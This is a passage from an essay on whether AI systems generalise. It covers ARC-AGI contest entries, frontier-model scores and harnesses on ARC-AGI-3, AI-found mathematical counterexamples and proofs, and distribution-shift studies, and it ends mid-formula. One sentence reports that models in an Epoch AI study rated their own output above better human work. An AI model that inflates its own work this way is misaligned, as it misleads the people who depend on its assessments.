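### The 2025 contest

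ARC Prize's yearly contest tests what a system can do with limited computing power. Each entry runs without internet access on four modest NVIDIA graphics processors and has up to 12 hours to solve 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. During the contest, entrants see their scores on 120 "semi-private" puzzles, but their scores on the other 120, which are private, decide the prizes.

A team from NVIDIA called NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%, and ARC Prize puts the cost at 20 cents a puzzle. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%. NVARC's model was small by commercial standards but had about 4 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as TRM.

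Nguyen and Trinh entered the following year's contest, and their paper *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes in detail how NVARC's released version of this system works. NVARC started from Qwen3, an open language model, cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, including one for each colour, and trained it on 3.26 million samples drawn from 104,539 puzzles. About 90% of the data was synthetic, with a language model writing both the puzzles and their code.

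For each new puzzle, the system makes 128 copies of the solved examples by combining eight rotations and flips with 16 recolourings, then trains a small set of extra parameters on them. It processes the test grid in 16 such versions and finds every sequence of colours with a total probability above 0.2. It then calculates the probability it assigns to each candidate answer in eight new versions, and submits the two candidates with the best combined results.

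NVARC's system therefore combines wide coverage with test-time training. The synthetic puzzles make it likely that a new puzzle resembles one the model has already seen, and the short training run adjusts the model to the details. Some much smaller entries also depended on large amounts of data. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 200 million parameters, built for the same hardware, whose makers generated more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles.

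Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. This evidence is thin because the gain could easily be luck. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC system unchanged three times and averaged 29.12% on the semi-private puzzles, about 2.4 points lower. They also found that scores from repeated runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

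### Twelve thousand rules that didn't help

Nguyen and Trinh tried to improve NVARC's model with better synthetic puzzles. They wrote a small programming language for grid transformations and used a search to collect 12,000 rules, each of which behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test inputs. Each puzzle had to rule out a shortlist of similar rules, and none of 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying an example's output or swapping two colours, could solve it. This gave 95,993 puzzles, each with a rule that a solver could in principle distinguish from its closest competitors.

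Training on the synthetic puzzles did not help, as it should have if practice on many clearly defined rules taught the model to find rules in general. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised the average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the four processors raised it to 33.06%. A model that also trained on all the synthetic puzzles scored 28.61%. No model trained on synthetic puzzles improved on the one trained only on real puzzles, even when the two were combined.

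The likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in many ways. Every synthetic input had six colours and a strip of cells along the edge that showed what each colour meant. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% of pairs in the public evaluation set. Each synthetic puzzle also applied its steps in a fixed order, whereas ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often have several interacting rules. Nguyen and Trinh report that the model learned to fit the synthetic puzzles, but what it learned evidently didn't carry over to real ones.

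The scaling explanation predicts this result, since the new puzzles added coverage of puzzles unlike the real ones. The result also fits the compression explanation, if the model found compact rules that depended on the strip of colours. It contradicts the hope that a large number of distinct rules is enough to teach a model of this size to abstract. NVARC's synthetic puzzles may have worked better because the language model that wrote them kept closer to the style of real ones.

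### From 24% to 91%

For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% on the private puzzles under the contest's limits on computing power. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed it, in results the organisers released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. All the winning systems can run offline and their code is public.

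The result shows that a system on modest hardware can solve nearly all of a set of puzzles that its developer has never seen, but EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) doesn't describe Chen's method. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, without tying either to a particular winner. That description could fit either a search for short programs or a model trained on millions of similar puzzles.

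Nguyen and Trinh's own entry is better documented, although its best score on the semi-private puzzles was 56.67%, far below the winners' scores. Most of its improvement over NVARC came from switching to newer general-purpose models that reason at length before answering. One of these was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They trained it further on 1,036 of its own worked solutions that had led to correct answers, and changed how they allocated its running time. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of the second change.

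The four processors can generate only about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each test grid. Nguyen and Trinh gave every grid one long attempt before giving any a second, because the model was rarely right when it reached its token limit and had to answer. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the rule and ran it on the solved examples. If the program reproduced them all, it supplied a second guess, which was usually correct.

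ARC Prize had measured the original Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% without the 12-hour limit, so most of the work on this entry went into recovering an ability the model already had. The team's best result came from a larger model that uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. They removed more than 40% of its experts, the parts of the network it switches between, to make it run efficiently on the contest hardware. They also gave it a tool for checking programs.

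The contest limits computation during the 12-hour run but not in earlier training. This entry's gain over 2025 came largely from scale in pretraining and from long reasoning, so it is not a success for small systems. Abstraction may still have played a part, because a program that reproduces every example is an explicit rule, and often a short one. But the model had to propose that rule, and training on a huge amount of text and code may have made many such rules familiar. The evidence points to both better coverage and better use of explicit rules, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

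Another result from 2026 is harder to credit to a large pretrained model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than four times TRM's score and slightly more than Nguyen and Trinh averaged with NVARC's model, which is about 50 times larger, so this level of performance evidently doesn't require a very large network. It may still require a large collection of puzzles, because Faisal doesn't report what the model trained on. If it learned from a thousand puzzles, the result would be the best evidence so far for the compression route. If it learned from millions of synthetic ones, the result would mostly show that a small network can retain what it learns from a wide range of examples.

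## Frontier models on unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematics

The contest's limits on computing power do not apply to frontier models, and by early 2026 the best frontier models scored far higher than the contest winners on the same kind of puzzle. In a survey published in March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues did not accept these scores as evidence of abstraction.

Vahdati and colleagues note that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 use the same basic concepts as those in ARC-AGI-1 but take about twice as many steps. They argue that a system that could combine concepts freely should therefore score only slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2, while one that had learned families of familiar puzzles should score much lower. Scores fell sharply for every type of system. One that evolves instructions written in plain English fell from 79.6% to 29.4%, one that builds up a library of small programs fell from 77.1% to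 26%, and HRM, a small network with a fast and a slow part, fell from 40.3% to 5%. Because the drop occurred across such different designs, they inferred that the systems share a weakness in combining familiar steps, which they thought more compute would not fix. In a preview of the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the best system scored only 12.58%.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5%, but each puzzle cost about $4,560, or 175 times as much. Across the few systems with published costs, the survey found that ten times the spending went with about 15 more points. It concludes that developers were mostly gaining accuracy by paying for more search, rather than by finding compact rules.

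### Problems with the argument

People's scores also fell between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The survey puts human performance at 100% on every version, but that figure counts a puzzle as solved if at least one person solved it. The survey also reports that the average person solved 76% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of those in ARC-AGI-2. That is a relative fall of 21%, compared with 23% for the best combination of commercial models at the time and 12% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The comparison is rough because different people took the two tests, but it suggests that a fall of this size does not show an inability to abstract, since most people would then lack that ability too.

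The cost figures are also weaker evidence against frontier models than they seem. Vahdati and colleagues value a person's time at $0.30–0.60 a puzzle and list Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 a puzzle. One model was therefore already cheaper and more accurate than the average person on the older test, although it scored only 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

They attribute most of a 390-fold fall in cost within a year, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, to running fewer attempts at once. But fewer attempts alone would have lowered the score. With six attempts, o3 scored 75.7% for $26, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. So the model must have improved, the price of computation must have dropped, or both.

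The survey acknowledges that the fall shrinks with scale. Later scores in *Results*, ARC Prize's running table, confirm this. The first two rows below come from the survey and the others from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 9% |
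| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 5% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 3% |

If errors compounded over twice as many steps, a score of 98.5% would fall to 97.0%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, only 1.2 points lower, so there is very little left for a missing abstraction to explain. The true fall may be slightly larger, because ten entries in ARC Prize's table scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which is probably the test's ceiling.

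Weaker models' scores still fall steeply from the first test to the second. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 84.5% on the first and 49.3% on the second. That is a relative fall of 42%, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro's a year earlier, and more than compounding errors would produce. So the steep fall looks like a stage that models pass through as they improve rather than a fixed limit of the approach, unless the leading companies have changed their architectures in ways they haven't described.

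### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tested the survey's argument better, because developers had spent years preparing for grid puzzles but had no such practice with ARC-AGI-3's games. At each step the player sees only a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, so the player must even work out which patches of colour are objects.

The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, then combines the results across games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means that the system finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A low score can mean that the system never finished, or that it finished after many aimless moves. Only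 actions count, so a model loses no credit for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

On the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, the best model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Faisal lists Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 81.2%. These scores are all under ARC Prize's standard conditions; with software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

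Vahdati and colleagues wrote that current systems largely lacked abilities including hypothesis-guided exploration, lasting memory and working out goals from sparse feedback. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

Every version of ARC has nevertheless started with very low scores, even though the models of the day did well on the version before. Perhaps models do well only once their developers have had time to prepare. On that view, the score that matters is the one a model gets in the first weeks of a new format, and the 0.51% in March 2026 was very low. The best systems have improved faster each time, though, taking about five years to pass 80% on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year on ARC-AGI-2 and under six months on ARC-AGI-3.

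Low starting scores are also partly due to how ARC Prize designs its tests. It builds each version to test what current models can't yet do, so the first scores would be low even if models had been generalising better every year. Some models still do well on the grid puzzles but badly at the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

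### Two ways to run the same model

A model plays one of these games through a long series of separate requests. The software around the model, called a harness, determines what the model can carry over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries over only the notes the model writes. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

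ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra under both, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The cost fell as reasoning effort rose, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves and so fewer requests. In the standard harness, maximum effort scored 24 points higher than medium effort and cost 46% less. In 2024, by contrast, o3's extra points came from running the same puzzle a thousand times.

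Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. When both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

Constantin also criticises a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold improvement in under two months. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep its reasoning and condense its history. No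 frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. If these settings also tripled Sol's semi-private score, it would be about 23%.

The adapter is fairer for comparing models with the human baseline, because people also remember what they have already tried. But the standard harness is more informative about compression, because the model has to fit what it has learned about a game into notes it wrote itself. GPT-6 Astra's lower score there suggests that its notes left out things it needed. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's main table, where the top models have adapters, but loses by 70.3% to 81.2% in the standard harness.

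### Rules written in shorthand

ARC Prize also examined what GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing and found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. The model recorded how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one of ARC Prize's examples, from a game labelled s5i5. The notes begin "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" and give the current level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Other notes matched each operation to the exact controls that performed it.

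The notes are conceptual compression in the sense used so far, because they keep the few variables that matter for the next move. One frame of the game has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so storing it cell by cell takes 16,384 bits. A 40-character line of notes takes about 320. This ratio overstates the saving, because the frame is repetitive and a good image format would shrink it a great deal. But image compression wouldn't identify the hub or which way it points.

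They also partly meet Krakauer and colleagues' demand for evidence that a system uses coarse-grained representations of its own. In the standard harness, the model's notes are its only memory of earlier requests, so whatever it learned early in a game could help later only if the notes contained it. Researchers usually have to intervene inside a network to establish that kind of dependence. With the adapter, where the scores are highest, the model can rely on its hidden reasoning instead, and outsiders can't tell how much it depends on the notes.

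Marcus, who has long criticised purely neural AI and argued for symbolic world models, called the finding vindicating, but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize's examples don't settle this, because they come from a test with precise rules, a small grid and a clear signal of success. A world model of a hospital ward or a market would have to leave out far more, and the AI would get much less feedback about whether it had left out the wrong things.

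Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, requires a frontier model to make the same kind of abstraction. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program that describes how the game works, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

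On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games while designing a harness. Even so, neither the reruns nor access to the games seems likely to account for an 82-point rise.

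A program that only stored past frames would pass a check against them, but it would be useless for planning because it couldn't predict the effect of an untried action. Schema's scores therefore suggest that the programs often contained real rules. Because Schema doesn't change the model's parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol must already have been able to write such rules in July. It seems either not to have written them by default or to have lacked the memory to benefit from them. GPT-6 Astra wrote them without a harness that required it to. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called the new model a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle a new environment.

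Approaches that don't centre on compact rules can also do well at these games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's paper competition with nearly the opposite approach, in which the model gets a complete record of its observations and actions and searches it with code. The complete record reduces the need to decide in advance what to keep. But the model still has to choose what to search for, so this approach may also involve some kind of rule.

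### Whether scale produced the abstractions

The evidence partly supports the view that scale has produced the conceptual compression its critics said was missing. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal help, and scores in it rose from 0.51% to 62.7% in about six months, so the improvement came from the models. In June 2026 the leading entry in the compute-limited contest for ARC-AGI-3 was a small open model that plays by writing and running code. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which built it, also credited its gains to better base models, along with the ability to see images, and found that hand-built tools made it worse.

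But a model can improve without more parameters, data or compute. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about how it worked. It may have had more training compute than GPT-5.6 Sol, a different design, or a great deal of reinforcement learning on games. Reinforcement learning on games would weaken the claim about abstraction most, because the training could have covered many of the kinds of game that ARC Prize makes.

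ARC Prize had already seen signs of such familiarity with the grid puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) noted that models used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC's data files without being told which number stood for which colour. The models had evidently been trained on ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025* treats this as a new form of contamination, in which training makes a model familiar with the test without including the particular puzzles.

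Recognising the format of a hidden puzzle reveals what sort of rule is likely, but not the rule itself. In terms of the Occam bound, the likely rules get short codes, so fewer examples are needed to identify the right one. Chollet's measure would count this as experience and lower the model's score, but ARC's scores aren't adjusted for it.

The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Developers can imitate the public games and use a language model to write as many similar ones as they want. GPT-5.6 Sol's plain scores were 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The gap could reflect some familiarity with the public set, though those games may just be easier. The semi-private games are also less secret than the contest's private set, because testing a commercial model on them means sending them to the company's servers.

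Practice could explain two of GPT-6 Astra's results as well as abstraction does. The model used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level, but those people were seeing the games for the first time, and someone who had played a thousand puzzle games would beat them too. It also scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off. A player working out unfamiliar rules would presumably need to think, whereas an experienced one might simply recognise a familiar mechanism. But the notes from s5i5 describe one particular game's layout and controls in detail, which the model could only have learned by playing it. The model probably relied on both practice and abstraction, with familiar mechanisms making it easier to form a compact description of each new game.

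One way to test whether a model has a good symbolic description of a game would be to change a rule halfway through and count how many actions the model needs to recover. A model with such a description should only have to edit one line of it. None of the published scores comes from such a test.

### A counterexample in 67 characters

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties because their solutions can't appear in the training text. They also measure something different from the games. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results at the games in July and was puzzled, because the same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines.

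On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media and thanked "my other close friend fable", meaning Anthropic's model. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a point (x, y, z) into another point. For each point, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around it. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that no two points close to that spot land in the same place. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and its current form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

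The map in Alpöge's post has these three outputs:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains, yet the map sends three different points, (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16), to (0, 2, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

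A little algebra shows where such points come from. Let u stand for 1 + xy. Wherever the third output is zero and x is not, the first two simplify to

u(u + 1)/x² and (4u + 2)/x.

These equal 0 and 2 only when u = 0 and x = 1, or u = −1 and x = −1. These solutions give the first two points, and the third has x = 0. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

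Expressing the idea required no new concept, and Keller could have written the formula down in 1939. Monash Lens quotes a contributor to a mathematics forum who remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, some smart undergraduate might write down a counterexample. The hard part was finding it. Without spaces, the formula takes 67 characters from a set of 13 symbols, or about 250 bits. That is less than the 300 bits allowed earlier for the rule of addition modulo 113, but there are more than 10⁷⁴ strings of that length, so blind search would never have reached it.

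Something must have narrowed the search enormously. The repeated use of 1 + xy looks deliberate, and the neat simplification is hard to attribute to luck. But we can't tell from the finished formula whether the model had a guiding idea or tried a great many variations on known families of maps. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the mathematician Abhishek Saha as calling the conjecture probably the biggest that AI had so far played a significant role in proving or disproving. He was judging the importance of the conjecture more than the depth of the method. A counterexample also refutes a general statement without replacing it, so in itself it explains very little, though mathematicians may yet extract a more general idea from it.

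### Polytopes and the strong force

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The original Hirsch conjecture, from 1957, was that the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners is at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between its opposite corners. Francisco Santos announced a counterexample in May 2010, as he recalls in *The Hirsch conjecture*.

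That left a weaker version, in which the longest necessary walk could exceed Hirsch's limit but would still grow only as some polynomial in the number of faces. The question matters in practice because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the weaker version too. Optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts described the question as one of the field's two big open problems. OpenAI released an AI solution to the other on the same day.

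Four months before the AI disproof, mathematicians had ruled out one natural route to a proof of the conjecture. In July 2026, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, asked a version of the same question about only coherent monotone paths, a well-behaved class that Billera and Sturmfels had introduced in 1992. Their work showed that a proof of the conjecture could not rely on these paths.

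This doesn't show that the model built on their work. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, so it is correct, but Lean only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't show whether the proof depends on a new concept or on a long combination of existing ones.

More is known about the case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof in November but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Much of the conceptual groundwork therefore seems to have come from people, although completing a construction that experts had been unable to finish may well have taken new ideas too.

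ARC Prize made a similar distinction in its review of the year. Faisal reports its view that frontier AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Its examples were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge produced with Claude, and a proof by OpenAI concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. ARC Prize connects these proofs to the games, which also require a player to set goals, plan, remember and explore. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

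Search and abstraction are hard to separate in these proofs, although the word "exhaustively" makes them sound like a success of search, and so of scale. Computation surely helped, because a proof checker lets a model discard wrong attempts as fast as it can produce them. But a long proof offers too many possible next steps for any amount of computing power to try, so a model also has to select the promising ones.

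The proofs would fit the compression explanation even if the models used only known concepts. Applying an idea from one part of mathematics to a problem in another is a good example of a compact abstraction carrying over to a new case, as the inverse square law carried over from gravity to electrostatics. The proofs do not settle the stronger claim that models invent such abstractions themselves. Models have read most of the mathematical literature, which contains an enormous number of concepts, and the evidence so far suggests they are very good at finding where those concepts apply. If mathematicians adopted a definition or method from an AI proof for other problems, that would be evidence that models also invent concepts, but a few months is not long enough for that to happen.

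### Research without a proof checker

Results were less favourable in Epoch AI's November 2026 study, in which no model met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees. When staff graded the results by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Performance varied by task, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

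In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Judging by the mathematical proofs, one would expect the models to reuse ideas. Their difficulty identifying key findings bears more directly on abstraction, because deciding which results matter means discarding most of them. GPT-6 Astra had seemed very good at doing this in the games.

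Differences in feedback may explain the result. In a game, a model that records the wrong variables soon makes a move that fails, and a flawed proof won't pass Lean. A research report has no such check, so the model has to detect the weaknesses in its first attempt itself, and it will often miss them if it rates its own work above something better. The result could also reflect the training data, which contains far fewer examples of unpublished analysis than of competition mathematics. Epoch AI could distinguish between these explanations by giving the models immediate, detailed criticism of their drafts. If the second drafts were much better, missing feedback would be the more likely cause.

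## Measured performance under distribution shift

Outsiders rarely know what a frontier model trained on, so they can't tell how unfamiliar a new game or an open problem was to it. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by creating the shift themselves. They change the pictures, the combinations of steps or the length of a task, and measure how far accuracy falls. Most of these experiments used older or very small models, and the earliest tested image recognition.

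### Changed pictures

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on images from a somewhat different source. The tests included variants of two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on ordinary images also did better on the shifted ones by a predictable amount, and lay close to a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. This relationship held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of the CIFAR-10 images and for a set of tissue images.

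Coverage alone can produce such a line. Suppose 90% of the ordinary images are easy and 10% are hard, while the shifted set is half easy and half hard. A system that recognises every easy image and a share *h* of the hard ones scores 0.9 + 0.1*h* on the ordinary set and 0.5 + 0.5*h* on the shifted one. Its shifted accuracy is five times its ordinary accuracy minus four, so a system that scores 95% on the ordinary set scores 75% on the shifted one, and a system that scores 98% scores 90%. A network that learned better rules as it grew could also produce a line. The result fits less well with the idea that some of these designs find abstractions while others only cover cases, because the designs that find abstractions should then lie well above the line.

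Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can also reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many details irrelevant to the answer. A network can fit a wrong label only by using something peculiar to that example, which irrelevant details can provide. Relying on those details does little harm until they change. As with Aaronson and colleagues' red pixel, ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem. The compression explanation predicts this kind of failure for a system that has not learned to ignore irrelevant detail.

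CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. It kept its accuracy on shifted images much better than earlier models did, and the possible causes included its larger training set and the concepts in the captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible causes separately and concluded that the main one was the choice of training data. Switching the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web, changed robustness substantially. The tests ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function. The paper also concludes that captions were useful mainly because they made training sets easy to assemble.

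This supports the coverage prediction that more data helps only in the conditions it covers. It fits less well with a simple scaling explanation based on the amount of data. It doesn't show whether the networks learned more cases from YFCC or learned better rules because YFCC made shortcuts less reliable.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often each concept occurred in the training data of models like CLIP, then tested the models on that concept without giving them further examples. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. With a hypothetical gain of eight points per tenfold increase, raising accuracy on a concept from 30% to 70% would take 100,000 times as many examples. The main charts leave out concepts that never occurred in the training data, for which average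 accuracy was much lower.

This is the pattern predicted for a system that relies on coverage. However, no network can infer a rare bird's appearance from a rule, so the result shows how much data rare concepts require, but it is weak evidence of whether the networks had found abstractions where they existed.

### School problems with new details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues) applies the same approach to mathematics by altering the details of school problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites it among studies in which irrelevant phrases or altered symbols substantially lowered language models' accuracy. A system that had reduced a problem to its relevant quantities would ignore an irrelevant phrase, so the drop is evidence against the models having learned a clean rule. They may still have learned some rule, since a model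 might calculate correctly but with the wrong numbers.

*The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the models it tested did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a competition for strong school students, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. This may be because the models' training data included some of the 2024 problems. Each edition has only a few dozen problems, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but the lower 2025 scores are consistent with what coverage predicts.

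### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch on an artificial task so that they could control what the models had seen. The inputs are strings of two to six letters, and the models learn two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in succession, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the answer. Written reasoning of this kind is called a chain of thought.

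On combinations of operations from the training data, the models got the reasoning and the answer exactly right every time. To test compositional generalisation, the ability to solve new combinations of parts learned separately, the researchers left one of the four possible combinations out of training. The models got 0.01% of the problems with that combination right. When the training data contained only one operation, applied twice, and the test required the other, the models got none right.

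The separate scores for reasoning and answers show more clearly what went wrong.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct reasoning | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

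In the first two cases, the models wrote the correct intermediate string but got the final answer wrong, apparently because they followed the most similar combination from training. In the last two, they applied the operations in the familiar order instead of the requested one, but their answers were still right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues count all of these as failures in their combined score, and see them as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

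Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to reach four. Those trained on a single number of steps failed when that number changed. Inserting a meaningless token into the question harmed performance more than deleting or replacing a token. Networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after further training on the task.

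These results match the predictions for narrow coverage, but the training data did little to favour a general procedure for applying any operation after any other. With only two operations and three combinations, a network can learn each combination as a separate task. The models varied enormously in size while the number of operations stayed almost the same, so the experiment shows that adding parameters can't make up for a lack of variety in operations. It is much weaker evidence about models whose training text contains thousands of operations in a vast number of combinations.

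Another of the study's results supports the opposite conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models a little further on the missing kind of problem, the models quickly learned to solve it. A fraction of 0.00015 of the new data was generally enough, which would be about 70 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. A system that stored cases would have needed examples of far more strings, so this result suggests that the models had already learned each operation in a general form and lacked only the knowledge that an operation could follow itself. Zhao and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the models depend on seeing similar patterns.

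Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it can't settle the matter. It says that the average loss on the test is at most

training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

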